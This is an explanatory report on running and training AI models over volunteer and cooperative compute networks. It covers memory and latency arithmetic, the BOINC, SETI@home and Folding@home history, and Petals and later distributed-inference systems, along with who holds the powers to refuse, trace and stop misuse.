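# Volunteer and cooperative compute networks for AI: scale, safety controls and accountability

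## What it takes to serve a model, and what shared oversight means

Volunteer and cooperative compute networks run or train AI models over the internet on machines owned by many separate people and institutions. In a volunteer network, the owners donate the computing. In a cooperative network, the members both supply and use the computing, and have a say in its rules. Donated computing is older than language models (Folding@home used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins), and several projects have since applied the idea to AI. Petals splits one language model across volunteers' machines, while in AI Horde each volunteer's machine runs whole requests under common rules.

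The usual alternative to a volunteer or cooperative network is a central operator, one organisation that runs the service and can change, restrict or stop it alone, as OpenAI can with ChatGPT. A network without such an operator has to find enough hardware to run a capable model and decide who can prevent abuse. These problems are connected because how the network divides a model among machines also determines who handles a user's request.

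### Weights, tokens and fast memory

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. During training, computers run the model over huge amounts of text and adjust the weights slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. Inference means running the trained model to produce an answer.

In a common format, each weight takes two bytes. At that size, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists 16 gigabytes (GB) for the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, 140 GB for the 70-billion-weight version and 350 GB for OpenAI's GPT-3. Rounding each weight to four bits cuts these figures to a quarter, usually with little loss of quality. The largest models are still large even at four bits. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights according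 to its model card, and SemiAnalysis lists its format as four-bit. Its weights therefore take up at least 1.4 terabytes, and holding them would require at least 59 graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each.

A model processes the user's whole prompt in one parallel pass, then generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. The chip has to read the weights from memory again for each token it generates. In the worked example of *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026), a 70-billion-weight model requires reading 140 GB of weights per token, while all the other data come to less than 1.4 GB. The arithmetic is quick by comparison, so memory speed limits how fast the model generates text, and the weights have to sit in the fast memory attached to the chip rather than on a disk.

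The shortest possible time per token for a single user is (W + K) / B, where W is the size of the weights, K is the size of the stored intermediate results for the text so far, and B is the rate at which the chip can read its memory. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, tested this formula on four Nvidia cards. On the L4, a modest card that reads 300 GB per second, a 15 GB model should need about 51 milliseconds per token, and it took 62. The formula was far less accurate on the H100, which is rated to read memory eleven times faster but achieved only 27% of that speed. Chen traced much of the gap to the fixed time it takes to launch each small operation.

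This is fairly good news for volunteers. With four-bit weights and well-matched software, the L4 took 17 milliseconds per token, compared with 12 for an H100 that Chen had tuned to reduce launch overhead. The H100 was still running uncompressed weights, so the comparison favors the cheaper L4. The choice of software also mattered a great deal. Two other four-bit methods on the same L4 took 45 and 59 milliseconds, hardly better than no compression.

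Many recent large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the weights are used to produce each token. Kimi K3, for example, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights. The design reduces the number of weights read per token but not the memory required, because every expert must stay loaded, as Patel and Singh point out. Such a model needs a lot of memory relative to its arithmetic, which is part of the appeal of pooling many ordinary machines.

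### Bandwidth, latency and three ways to divide the work

Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection carries per second. Latency is the delay before a message arrives, however short the message. A home connection has low bandwidth by data-centre standards, as the table shows for the 140 GB of a 70-billion-weight model. The memory speeds are those Chen used. The data-centre link speeds come from *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), and the home upload speed from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

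| Path | Bandwidth | Time to move 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip and its own memory | 3,350 GB per second | 0.04 seconds |
| L4 chip and its own memory | 300 GB per second | 0.5 seconds |
| Chips within one server | over 500 GB per second | under 0.3 seconds |
| Servers within one cluster | over 25 GB per second | under 6 seconds |
| Typical home upload | 0.0075 GB per second (60 megabits) | about 5 hours |

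Nobody can therefore fetch the weights over a home connection for each token. The weights have to stay where they are, and the machines can exchange only much smaller data. The kind of data depends on how the network divides the work.

In the simplest arrangement, each worker (a participant's machine that computes for the network) holds a complete model and answers requests on its own. Each request and answer is only a few kilobytes of text, so almost any connection is fast enough. The worker's memory limits the size of the model. A 24 GB card can hold an 8-billion-weight model uncompressed, or one with perhaps 40 billion weights compressed to four bits each. Adding a thousand such workers would let the network serve more people, but not run a larger model.

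Several machines can instead split one model between them. A model is a stack of layers (Kimi K3 has 93), and in pipeline parallelism each machine computes some of the layers and passes the result to the next. For a 70-billion-weight Llama model that result is 8,192 numbers per token, about 16 kilobytes, which a 60-megabit connection sends in two milliseconds. Bandwidth hardly matters at that size, but latency does, because every token has to visit every machine in turn. Suppose seven L4 cards hold 20 GB of the model each, and suppose each message takes 50 milliseconds to arrive. Reading the weights takes 0.47 seconds per token and the seven delays add another 0.35, and a faster connection would barely change that total. (Long prompts are different. The machines handle a thousand prompt tokens together, and those take over two seconds to send at each step.)

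Training one model on many machines reverses the problem, because the volume of data exchanged matters far more than network delay. In data parallelism, every participant holds the whole model and works on different data, then combines its changes to all the weights with everyone else's. Chips in a data centre do this several times a second, according to Transformer's AI policy article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI estimated how long the same process would take over home connections for a model of 671 billion weights. Each exchange would take about eight days, which makes a delay of 50 milliseconds negligible, and the full run of some 235,000 exchanges would take about 5,000 years.

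Projects that train over the internet therefore exchange changes far less often. One method lets participants take up to 500 training steps between exchanges, for a loss of quality that is small at first and grows with the number of participants. Latency does limit training eventually, but a long way off. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts that "latency wall" at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, a thousand times beyond the point where moving data becomes the bottleneck. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, the unit in which researchers count training compute.)

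How the work is divided also affects control. A worker that runs whole jobs has the complete request in its memory, so its owner could in principle inspect or reject it. When machines split a model, each handles only a fragment of the computation, possibly in a different country from the next. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, lists this as a weakness of any rule that one country enforces on its own territory. Training involves no user requests to refuse, and control means deciding who contributes, what data they use and who gets the finished weights.

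### Four meanings of "decentralised"

People call all of these networks decentralised, which by itself conveys little. Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026), in *Defining Decentralization*, argue that the word has a definite meaning only once the speaker names both the thing in question and the relation that matters, such as ownership or authority. For AI networks, four questions cover most of what people mean:

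- Who owns the machines? It may be one company, a few institutions or thousands of individuals.
- Who may join? A permissionless network is open to any participant who meets the technical requirements. A whitelisted one admits only participants whom someone has approved beforehand.
- Who sets the rules? Someone chooses the model, writes the software and decides what counts as abuse, and that may be a single person even where thousands own the machines.
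- Who holds the weights? One organisation may keep them, participants may each hold a part, or the developer may publish them for anyone to download and run. The last case is known as open weights. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) counts a model as open in this sense even if the public gets the weights by some route other than a download.

Federated learning trains one model on data held by many separate clients, such as phones or hospitals, while a central server or service provider coordinates the training. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a setting in which the raw data never leave the client. However, *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Google system in which phones upload encrypted data that only pre-approved,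 publicly logged programs can process.

Google trains models for its Android keyboard this way. Users own the phones and can opt out, but Google sets the rules and decides what the model learns and whether to release it.

Szeląg and colleagues express this as two counts. For any component of a system, λ is the number of machines that carry it, and μ is the number of independent centres those machines fall under, given the chosen relation. The component is distributed if λ > 1 and decentralised if μ > 1. In their example of federated learning with four clients and one server, data ownership and authority over local training each have μ = 4, but authority over combining the results has μ = 1. A single component can also be distributed without being decentralised. Four machines that check transactions for one owner give λ = 4 and μ = 1, and adding more machines under the same owner does not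 change μ.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, define their terms more strictly. They reserve "decentralised training" for runs on community-provided machines with no central coordinator, and use "distributed" when one organisation trains across several sites. They also identify two central elements that tend to remain: a single server that merges everyone's updates, and an organisation that assigns the work and monitors the machines. As of July 2025, they knew of no training protocol that had become fully decentralised.

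### Six powers of oversight

Shared oversight means that several independent parties hold the powers to set rules, check behaviour, remove participants and stop the service. To compare real networks, it helps to divide oversight into six powers, each of which depends on controlling something specific. The gateway in the table is the software that receives users' requests and sends them to workers.

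| Power | What its holder needs |
|---|---|
| Refuse a request | Control of the gateway, or of the workers that would run the request |
| Detect misuse | Access to requests and answers, or to patterns across many of them |
| Trace misuse to a person | Records that link a request to an account and the account to a real identity |
| Remove a participant | A way to exclude a user or worker and prevent a return under a new name |
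| Change or stop the model | Control of the weights in use, or of machines the service cannot do without |
| Answer to outsiders | A person or organisation that victims, courts and regulators can reach |

A central operator can hold all six. A person who runs open weights on a private machine is at the opposite extreme, where, as *Beyond Training* notes, there is no shared monitoring. The International AI Safety Report 2026 likewise finds misuse harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Volunteer and cooperative networks fall between these extremes because they have a common system that somebody could monitor.

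The powers depend on one another. A network that can detect misuse but cannot trace it can only refuse each bad request as it comes. Removal achieves little in a permissionless network where a new account is free. Sharing a power can weaken or strengthen it, depending on how many parties have to act. If each worker runs whole jobs and the gateway keeps trying until one accepts, a request fails only if every available worker refuses it. But when machines split a model and only one holds a given set of layers, that machine's owner can block a request alone, and can also halt the service for everybody.

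An older literature on shared control began with resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies to AI the principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom drew from communities that had managed such resources for generations. They include clear membership, a say in the rules for the people affected by them, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that grow with the offence. Much of this carries over to detecting misuse and removing participants. The principles fit less well when the harm falls on people outside the group. Ostrom's fishers were protecting a stock they all depended on, whereas the victim of a scam written with a volunteer network's model is probably not a member and so has no vote. Monitors who answer only to members may have little reason to care about that victim, so answering to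 outsiders has to count as a separate power.

The power to stop a model also depends on hardware. Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing weights does not by itself put a model beyond control, because running one at scale still takes specialised chips, mostly in large clusters that governments can find. They worry about a true peer-to-peer network, with "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". A network's refusal to give someone access also matters more when the model is large. Someone refused access to an open 8-billion-weight model can download it and run it on one 24 GB card the same evening. Running Kimi K3 would take 59 of those cards, so a refusal there would be a real obstacle.

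## SETI@home, BOINC and Folding@home: donated computing before language models

The first large volunteer computing projects in science were SETI@home and Folding@home. A group at the University of California, Berkeley launched SETI@home in May 1999 to search recordings from the Arecibo radio telescope for signals from other civilisations. Folding@home began in 2000 and simulates how proteins involved in disease move. Both projects had to get reliable answers from strangers' machines. Berkeley researchers built their solution into general-purpose software called BOINC, and by the end of 2018 most of the world's 30 or so volunteer computing projects used it.

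### One work unit through BOINC

*SETI@home* (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project cut telescope recordings into work units. Each unit covers 107 seconds of a narrow slice of the radio band and is about half a megabyte. An ordinary processor typically took a little over two hours to search a unit, and an Nvidia graphics card about nine minutes.

Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, sets out what happens to such a job:

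1. The project's server creates several copies of the job, usually two.
2. A volunteer's machine contacts the server for work and reports its processor, memory and software. The server picks a job that the machine can probably finish before a deadline. It never gives two copies of one job to the same volunteer.
3. The machine downloads the program and the data, does the computation in the background and uploads the result. If the deadline passes without a result, the server issues another copy.
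4. When enough copies have come back (this number is the quorum), a program on the server compares them. If a strict majority agree, the server keeps one as the official result. Otherwise it issues further copies, up to a limit.
5. The server grants credit to every volunteer whose result matches the official one, even if it arrives late.

The results from two copies of a job do not have to match exactly, because processors round numbers differently. SETI@home accepted two results if their frequencies were within 0.1 Hz and measures such as signal power were within 1%. Simulations of moving molecules are harder to compare, because a tiny rounding difference can grow until the results no longer look alike. For these, BOINC can send all the copies of a job to machines of the same type, which compute identical results.

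One unit of credit represents a day's work by a processor rated at a billion operations per second. Projects rank volunteers and teams by credit on public leaderboards, and some SETI@home volunteers bought computers with several graphics cards to raise their rank. Others tried to get credit for work they had not done. Cheating is easy in a project that tests for prime numbers, because the answer is usually the same and a volunteer can send it every time without running the test. Anderson's remedy is to make the program also return some of its intermediate results.

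### Checking fewer of the answers

Running every job twice wastes half the computing power, and adaptive replication recovers most of it. The server counts how many results in a row from each machine and program version have matched the duplicate results. Once the count passes a threshold, the server duplicates only some of that machine's jobs, with a probability that falls towards zero as the count rises. At SETI@home, a machine that failed a check had all its jobs checked again until it had built up a new record of matching results. Korpela and colleagues report that the overhead fell from 50% of the computing power to a few percent.

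Duplicating fewer jobs lets some false results through. If the server duplicates 2% of a trusted machine's jobs and the owner starts returning only false results, the server will accept 49 of them on average before a check exposes the machine. Anderson argues that the overall error rate stays low even with some malicious volunteers, which is plausible when the vast majority of machines are reliable. SETI@home could also tolerate a few errors, because its later analysis looked for signals that persisted over long periods. The team is now observing its 200 best candidates again with a telescope in China.

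Luis Sarmenta, who coined the term "volunteer computing", proposed spot checks as a defence against saboteurs. The server gives a worker a job whose answer it already knows, and excludes the worker if the result is wrong. If a fraction q of all jobs are spot checks and a saboteur falsifies a fraction s of results, the chance of surviving n jobs is (1 − qs)ⁿ. With 5% spot checks, a worker that falsifies everything has a 0.6% chance of lasting 100 jobs. A worker that falsifies one result in ten has a 61% chance. Spot checks are therefore good at removing blatant cheats and slow to find occasional ones. (Networks that pay their workers need such audits even more, since a faked result there earns money.)

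### A million volunteers, then far fewer

SETI@home peaked at about one million active participants in the year after its launch. The table gives later figures. The SETI@home figures come from Korpela and colleagues, and the 2018 total comes from Anderson.

| Network | Date | Active machines | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SETI@home | 2006 | 350,000 | 1 × 10¹⁴ |
| All volunteer projects | late 2018 | 700,000 | 9.3 × 10¹⁶ |
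| SETI@home | 2020 | 140,000 | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Folding@home | spring 2020 | over 1,000,000 | 1.0 to 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Folding@home | October 2025 | – | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ |

While SETI@home lost more than half its machines, its computing power grew sixfold because home computers got faster and gained graphics cards that could do general-purpose computing.

Folding@home grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it began studying the proteins of the new coronavirus. The higher peak figure in the table comes from the project's announcement of 13 April 2020, reproduced in Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020). It is probably an overestimate, judging by how the project calculated its March total. Shilov (2020), in *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale*, explained that the March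 total counted every machine that had returned any work in the previous 50 days. The project also converted graphics-card operations into the larger number that an ordinary processor would need, which roughly doubled the March totals.

The project's scientists were more cautious in their own paper. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, counted only machines active within a three-day window and assumed that each was slower than a card from before 2015. They still arrived at 1.01 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, five times the peak of Summit, then the fastest conventional supercomputer. (A network of the same size would do far worse at training an AI model, where the workers have to exchange so much more data.)

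By the end of October 2025, Folding@home's statistics showed about 1% of the April 2020 figure. In an August 2025 forum thread, *How many people are really contributing to F@H?*, one volunteer estimated that about 350 users did most of the work and another 3,500 did the rest. All these totals may be unreliable. In another thread, *F@H OS Stats*, a volunteer noticed that the reported computing power had risen tenfold overnight when the statistics page changed format.

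SETI@home stopped sending out work in 2020. Among the BOINC projects still running, GPUGRID (2026) lists 1,754 active computers and MilkyWay@home lists 11,618 that run Windows. The much larger figure in World Community Grid's *By project* (2026), 819,837 members, counts everyone who has ever joined.

Publicity explains much of the rise and fall in volunteer numbers. SETI@home lost volunteers gradually once the early media coverage ended. Folding@home grew when people who felt helpless saw a chance to act, according to Zimmerman and colleagues. A post in the forum thread *Historical TFLOPS stats* mentions a "COVID era downturn" visible in charts of the project's activity, but does not explain it. Anderson also blames BOINC's structure. Each project had to advertise under its own name, volunteers tended to stay with the projects they knew, and few scientists would set up a server with no guarantee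 that anyone would join. Intel, HTC and Samsung each promoted a branded version of the software, with little lasting effect.

Folding@home's *Happy 2026! (belated)* (2026) reports cuts to the project's US government grants. It also says that a Microsoft team used the project's data to train an AI model that imitates the simulations with a fraction of the computing. The project presents this as a help to its research, though such models could also reduce the need for volunteers.

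### Work that could wait

These projects succeeded partly because their calculations were easy to distribute. SETI@home's work units did not depend on one another, so volunteers' machines did not have to communicate with each other. A 60-megabit connection can download a half-megabyte work unit in 0.07 seconds, and each unit took a machine hours to process. The bottleneck was on the server side, where sending out work units filled the laboratory's 100-megabit connection and the team had to rent a faster one.

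Protein simulation is harder to divide among volunteers' machines, because each moment of a simulation depends on the one before. *A Trust-Based Approach for Volunteer-Based Distributed Computing* (2021) puts the speed of a single processor core at about 20 nanoseconds of protein movement per day. At that rate, one core would take almost 14,000 years to simulate the 0.1 seconds that Folding@home simulated for its coronavirus work. Researchers got around this by running many short simulations from different starting shapes and combining them statistically. To study how the virus's spike protein opens, they ran a batch of simulations, mapped the shapes that appeared, and started another batch from the most promising ones. They then used shapes from these runs to start a much larger set on volunteers' machines. Each machine contacted the server only when it started and finished a job, which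 took from tens of minutes to a few days.

Nobody was waiting for any particular result, either. Anderson suggested a deadline of a few weeks for work where only the total output matters. The data were not secret, and a volunteer who opened a SETI@home work unit would have found radio noise. Anderson thought medical research on patient data would become possible only with processors that can hide a computation from the computer's owner.

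### Who was in charge

Hundreds of thousands of people owned the machines, but one research group ran each project. In the notation of Szeląg and colleagues, authority over the work had μ = 1. Each BOINC project is independent, and its research group chooses the programs, submits or approves the jobs and operates the server. Folding@home used its own software but was run in a similar way. WashU's *Computational biology project aims to better understand protein folding* reports that Folding@home's founder, Vijay Pande, led it for 18 years and then chose Greg Bowman as his successor. When the Berkeley team stopped sending out SETI@home work, the owners of 140,000 computers could not continue it.

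Volunteers chose their projects, set each one's share of their computer's time, and could refuse work from a given field of science or a given place. They could leave at any time. Where a project published its source code, they could compile the program themselves, and SETI@home adopted several faster versions that its volunteers wrote. Volunteers also moderated the message boards. None of this gave them a formal say in a project's rules, so these were volunteer networks rather than cooperative ones.

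Installing BOINC lets someone else's program run on a home computer. The main protection is code signing, in which the project attaches a cryptographic signature to each program file. Anderson recommends keeping the secret signing key on a computer with no network connection, so that someone who breaks into the project's server cannot use the server to send malware to volunteers. On Windows and Mac computers, BOINC also runs programs under a restricted account that cannot open the owner's files. Some projects add a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one.

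A signature proves who released a program, but not what the program does. Volunteers had to rely on the restricted account and their own judgement of the research group to protect them from a dishonest project. Science United, a later service from the BOINC team, reduced the need for that judgement by vetting projects and assigning volunteers to them by field of science.

### How far the comparison with serving a model holds

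Part of this carries over to language models. Requests from different users are independent, so if each worker holds a complete model, a server can hand out requests much as BOINC hands out work units. A typical request is smaller than a SETI@home work unit. The weights are much larger, but BOINC can leave files on a volunteer's disk between jobs, so each worker would need to download them only once. Memory is a tighter limit, since the average device in Anderson's 2018 figures had 11.4 GB, too little for an 8-billion-weight model without compression. Splitting a larger model between machines would make their work interdependent, and BOINC relies on independent jobs.

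Speed is a more serious problem. Chatbot users expect a reply within seconds, but BOINC may wait weeks before replacing a worker that has disappeared. Anderson wrote that completing jobs as fast as possible would require reworking all of BOINC's scheduling.

The quorum also works badly for text. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so two honest workers can give different answers to the same question. Even without the randomness, a rounding difference can change one token, and every later token depends on it. A 1% tolerance is no use for comparing sentences. Sending both copies to identical machines with identical settings would help, but the network would still do the work twice, the user would wait for the slower machine, and two strangers would receive the private prompt instead of one.

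The biggest difference between these projects and a public model service is who submits the work. SETI@home's own scientists created every job, so nobody had to ask whether a job was harmful, whereas a public model service accepts requests from people its operators have never met. BOINC compares workers' results to protect a project from bad workers, and code signing protects volunteers from bad software, but neither would stop a user from requesting a phishing email. If two workers produced the same phishing email, it would pass the quorum and both would receive credit. The closest BOINC came to serving outside users was a prototype at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, which was to pass on selected jobs from the centre's scientists. These scientists were already clients of the centre, which presumably knew who they were.

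## Petals: one model split across volunteers' machines

Petals can spread one large model over several volunteers' machines, which BOINC cannot do because it hands out independent jobs. Researchers at Yandex, HSE University, Hugging Face and other institutions introduced Petals in 2022 to run BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion weights that needs more than 350 GB of memory at two bytes per weight. People without that much fast memory could instead use offloading, which keeps the weights in ordinary memory or on disk and copies them to one graphics card, a few layers at a time, for every token.

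### From prompt to token

*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Petals divides a model among workers and chooses which ones to use. Each worker ("server" in the Petals papers) holds as many consecutive layers as fit on its graphics card. It lists these layers and its speed in a distributed hash table, a directory that the participants' machines store jointly so that no central machine has to keep it. The user runs a small program, the client, which reads the directory and measures the network delay to each candidate worker. The client then looks for the chain of workers that together hold every layer and have the lowest total computing time and network delay.

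The client holds only the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back, which make up less than 3% of BLOOM's weights. For each token, the client looks up a list of 14,336 numbers and sends the list to the first worker. That worker runs its layers and passes the resulting numbers, called activations, to the next worker. The last worker returns its activations to the client, which calculates the probability of each possible next token and picks one. The client then repeats the process with that token.

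*Petals* (2022), the first paper on the system, describes how each worker keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens during a session. Only the newest token's activations then have to cross the network. If a worker disconnects, its stored results are lost, so the client keeps a copy of all the activations that went into each part of the chain. When a worker fails, the client bans it, finds one or more others with the same layers, and sends them the stored activations in one batch. The replacements rebuild the missing results, and the other workers don't have to repeat any work. For a 1,000-token conversation with a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the client would resend about 16 MB, which would take about two seconds on a typical home connection.

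Borzunov and colleagues tested this on a small version of BLOOM with simulated failures. When nothing failed, a conventional system that restarts from scratch after a fault generated 17.1 tokens per second, compared with 11.4 for Petals. On sequences of 1,024 tokens, with a 0.1% chance of failure at each transfer, the conventional system generated 0.48 tokens per second and Petals 7.76. At a 1% chance, the conventional system did not finish within an hour.

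### How workers choose their layers

A chain cannot form if no worker holds one of the layers, and it runs slowly if too few do. Petals has no central scheduler to prevent this, so each worker chooses its own layers using the same rule. Before joining, a worker measures how many tokens per second its graphics card and its internet connection can each handle, and takes the lower number as its throughput. For every layer *i*, it adds up the throughput of all the workers that hold that layer to get the total, *tᵢ*. The whole pool of workers, which Petals users call the swarm, can go no faster than its lowest *tᵢ*.

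Suppose a six-layer model has totals of 40, 40, 10, 10, 30 and 30 tokens per second, and a new worker has room for three layers. For each set of three consecutive layers, the worker sorts the totals from lowest to highest, then compares the sorted lists in dictionary order. Layers 3 to 5 give (10, 10, 30), which comes first, so the worker takes those layers. If its throughput is 20 tokens per second, the lowest total rises from 10 to 30 and the swarm's throughput triples.

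Workers also leave, so the others check periodically whether they should switch layers. A worker that switches drops the stored results of any session in progress, so it does so only if it predicts that the swarm's throughput will rise by at least 20% once the other workers have adjusted too. Borzunov and colleagues simulated 206 machines that came and went in a daily cycle, with over 100 active at the peak and as few as 15 at the low point. Under this rule, throughput stayed within 10 to 15% of the best possible most of the time. When workers picked layers at random, they usually failed to form a complete chain.

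### Speeds in 2023

The table shows how many tokens per second each user received for sequences of 128 tokens. Borzunov and colleagues compressed Llama 2 to four bits per weight and BLOOM to eight. The delays are round-trip times.

| Model | Machines | Network | Petals | Offloading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 3 with a T4 card | 1 gigabit, under 5 ms | 2.29 | 0.14 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3 with a T4 card | 100 megabits, 100 ms | 1.57 | 0.14 |
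| BLOOM 176B | 3 with an A100 card | 1 gigabit, under 5 ms | 1.71 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM 176B | 3 with an A100 card | 100 megabits, 100 ms | 1.23 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM 176B | 10 with an RTX 3090 card, 10 users at once | 100 megabits, 100 ms | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| BLOOM 176B | 14 personal and university machines in Europe and North America | Real internet, 100 megabits to 1 gigabit | 0.83 | 0.18 (theoretical best) |

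Llama 2 ran just as fast at 100 megabits per second as at 1 gigabit per second when the delay was low, but a 100-millisecond round trip added 0.20 seconds to every token. That matches four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds: one to the first worker, two between workers and one back to the client.

The paper's headline claim is that Petals runs up to ten times as fast as offloading. On the 14 real machines, it was 4.6 times as fast as the theoretical best for offloading, a stricter comparison because that figure assumes a graphics card with infinite computing speed. Offloading did better at bulk work, where it can copy a layer once and use it on a large batch of text. With 64 sequences at a time and the slower network, the three A100 machines processed 112 tokens per second through Petals, compared with 152 for offloading.

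These speeds are out of date, and they were always too slow for comfortable chat. At 0.83 tokens per second, a 400-token answer took eight minutes. The project later moved to larger models. Its README, reproduced by the software catalogue ecosyste.ms, gives a command for hosting part of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, though this does not show that enough volunteers ever ran the command.

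It is unclear whether the public swarm still serves anyone. In 2026, SourcePulse's *petals by bigscience-workshop* listed the last code change as two years old and the project's responsiveness as inactive. The project's chatbot site last changed in April 2024, according to ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*. Old software can keep running for as long as volunteers leave their machines on, but they had little reason to, because anyone could use the swarm without contributing to it. Borzunov and colleagues suggested reward points as a remedy. The README offers volunteers who host ten or more layers a mention on the project's status page.

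### A trillion weights over home connections

Open models have grown since 2023, and many now write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. A model with a trillion weights at four bits each needs about 500 GB, which means at least 21 graphics cards of 24 GB. If each card is in a different home, one of them the user's, every token requires 21 messages between homes. At 60 milliseconds per message, that adds up to 1.26 seconds per token, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 3.5 hours.

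This counts only the network delay. A fuller estimate is

time per token ≈ *n* × *h* + *R* / *B*

where *n* is the number of trips, *h* the delay of each, *R* the amount of weights the model reads per token and *B* the memory speed of the cards. The table changes one assumption at a time. The memory speed is that of the L4 card, 300 GB per second, and the first row and the last three ignore reading time.

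| Assumption | Time per token | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 21 homes, 60 ms per trip | 1.26 seconds | 3.5 hours |
| Add reading time, all weights used | 2.93 seconds | 8.1 hours |
| Add reading time, 4% of weights used | 1.33 seconds | 3.7 hours |
| 6 machines with four cards each | 0.36 seconds | 1 hour |
| 21 machines in one region, 10 ms per trip | 0.21 seconds | 35 minutes |
| Three tokens accepted per pass | 0.42 seconds | 70 minutes |

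A mixture-of-experts model nearly eliminates the reading time, but it needs just as many cards and so just as many trips. The design can even add trips by encouraging developers to build models with more weights. If each of the 59 cards for Kimi K3 were in a separate home, 10,000 tokens would take almost ten hours.

Shorter and fewer trips between machines help most, which favours a few well-equipped machines near one another over many in scattered homes. With six machines 10 milliseconds apart, the network delay for the whole answer would be ten minutes.

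Batching, or processing several users' requests together, raises the total output without shortening anyone's wait. While one user's token is travelling, the workers can compute for others. If the machines and connections can keep up, 100 simultaneous users might together receive 79 tokens per second, but each would still wait 3.5 hours.

The last row assumes speculative decoding. A small draft model on the user's machine guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Every accepted guess saves a journey through the whole chain, but the guesses make each message larger. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, derive the bandwidth above which the trade pays off. Leaving out computing time, their condition is

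*S* > *b*(*N* − *a*)*D* / ((*a* − 1)*h*)

where *S* is the bandwidth, *b* the number of requests in a batch, *N* the number of guessed tokens sent per request, *a* the average number of tokens gained per pass, and *D* the size of one token's activations. With eight guesses, three tokens gained, 16 kilobytes per token and a 60-millisecond delay, one user needs only about 5 megabits per second, well within a home connection. A batch of 32 users needs about 170. Speculative decoding therefore suits a single impatient user much better than a busy network.

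### What later systems measured

Chen and colleagues built BloomBee, an extension of Petals for work that can wait, such as processing large sets of documents. They first ran Petals on three machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, using a 30-billion-parameter Llama model and batches of 32 requests. Moving activations between sites took 57% of the time. At that batch size, each message was 416 kilobytes, so bandwidth mattered as well as delay.

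BloomBee compresses the activations without loss and splits each batch into smaller ones, so that a worker can compute one while sending another. It can also move a graphics card's stored results into ordinary memory, which frees space for more layers and shortens the chain by one machine. With connections throttled to 20 megabits per second, it reached 67 tokens per second, 1.76 times as fast as Petals. On real machines in California, New Jersey and Canada, the gain was smaller, with BloomBee reaching 108 tokens per second and Petals 89. Those are totals for 32 requests, so BloomBee generated about 3.4 tokens per second for each request. Speculative decoding raised throughput by 12.5% on a data-centre network and lowered it by a fifth at 250 megabits per second, as expected with such large batches.

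*PARALLAX* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Gradient and its university partners that focuses on choosing which machines to use. It keeps each copy of the model within one region and prefers chains with few workers. When a request arrives, the system picks the fastest route through the available copies, using delays that the workers publish every second or two. Parallax averaged 1.58 times the throughput of HexGen, an earlier system for mixed hardware. The paper's abstract refers to "real volunteer nodes", but the test used seven graphics cards in data centres about 10 milliseconds apart. The model, Qwen3-32B, was also much smaller than BLOOM. The results are therefore good evidence for the scheduling method but weak evidence of how it would perform on home machines.

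Other designs avoid splitting a model where they can. *PlanetServe* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the NSDI networking conference in 2026, puts a complete model on every worker and forwards each request to a worker that has already processed one with a similar opening. This more than halved the average delay in a test where many requests shared openings. The 16 workers were cloud machines with artificial network delays, and their models had only 8 or 14 billion weights.

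*Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) is a working tool that combines both approaches. It runs a model on the user's own machine if it fits, sends the request to another machine that has the model loaded, or splits the layers among several machines. Users can join a public mesh or start a private one by invitation. According to the README, the round trip to any machine in a split can take at most 80 milliseconds, and the developers cut the number of round trips per token from 558 to 8. If each round trip takes 20 milliseconds, that reduces the time spent waiting on the network from about 11 seconds per token to 0.16.

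The README describes another option for mixture-of-experts models. Each machine holds the shared part of the model, the most important experts and some of the others, and answers requests without communicating with other machines. It cannot use the experts it lacks, and the README does not report how much this reduces quality.

*Mesh LLM* has a listed speed of 16 tokens per second for a 235-billion-weight model split in two, much faster than Petals managed in 2023. A contributor with the username i386 measured this in a home laboratory with a simulated delay of 5 milliseconds, and wrote on Hacker News that splits work well across a city but are "not super fast" across the world. The laboratory's two Mac Studios have 384 GB of memory between them, more than most volunteers could offer.

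### What a worker's owner can read

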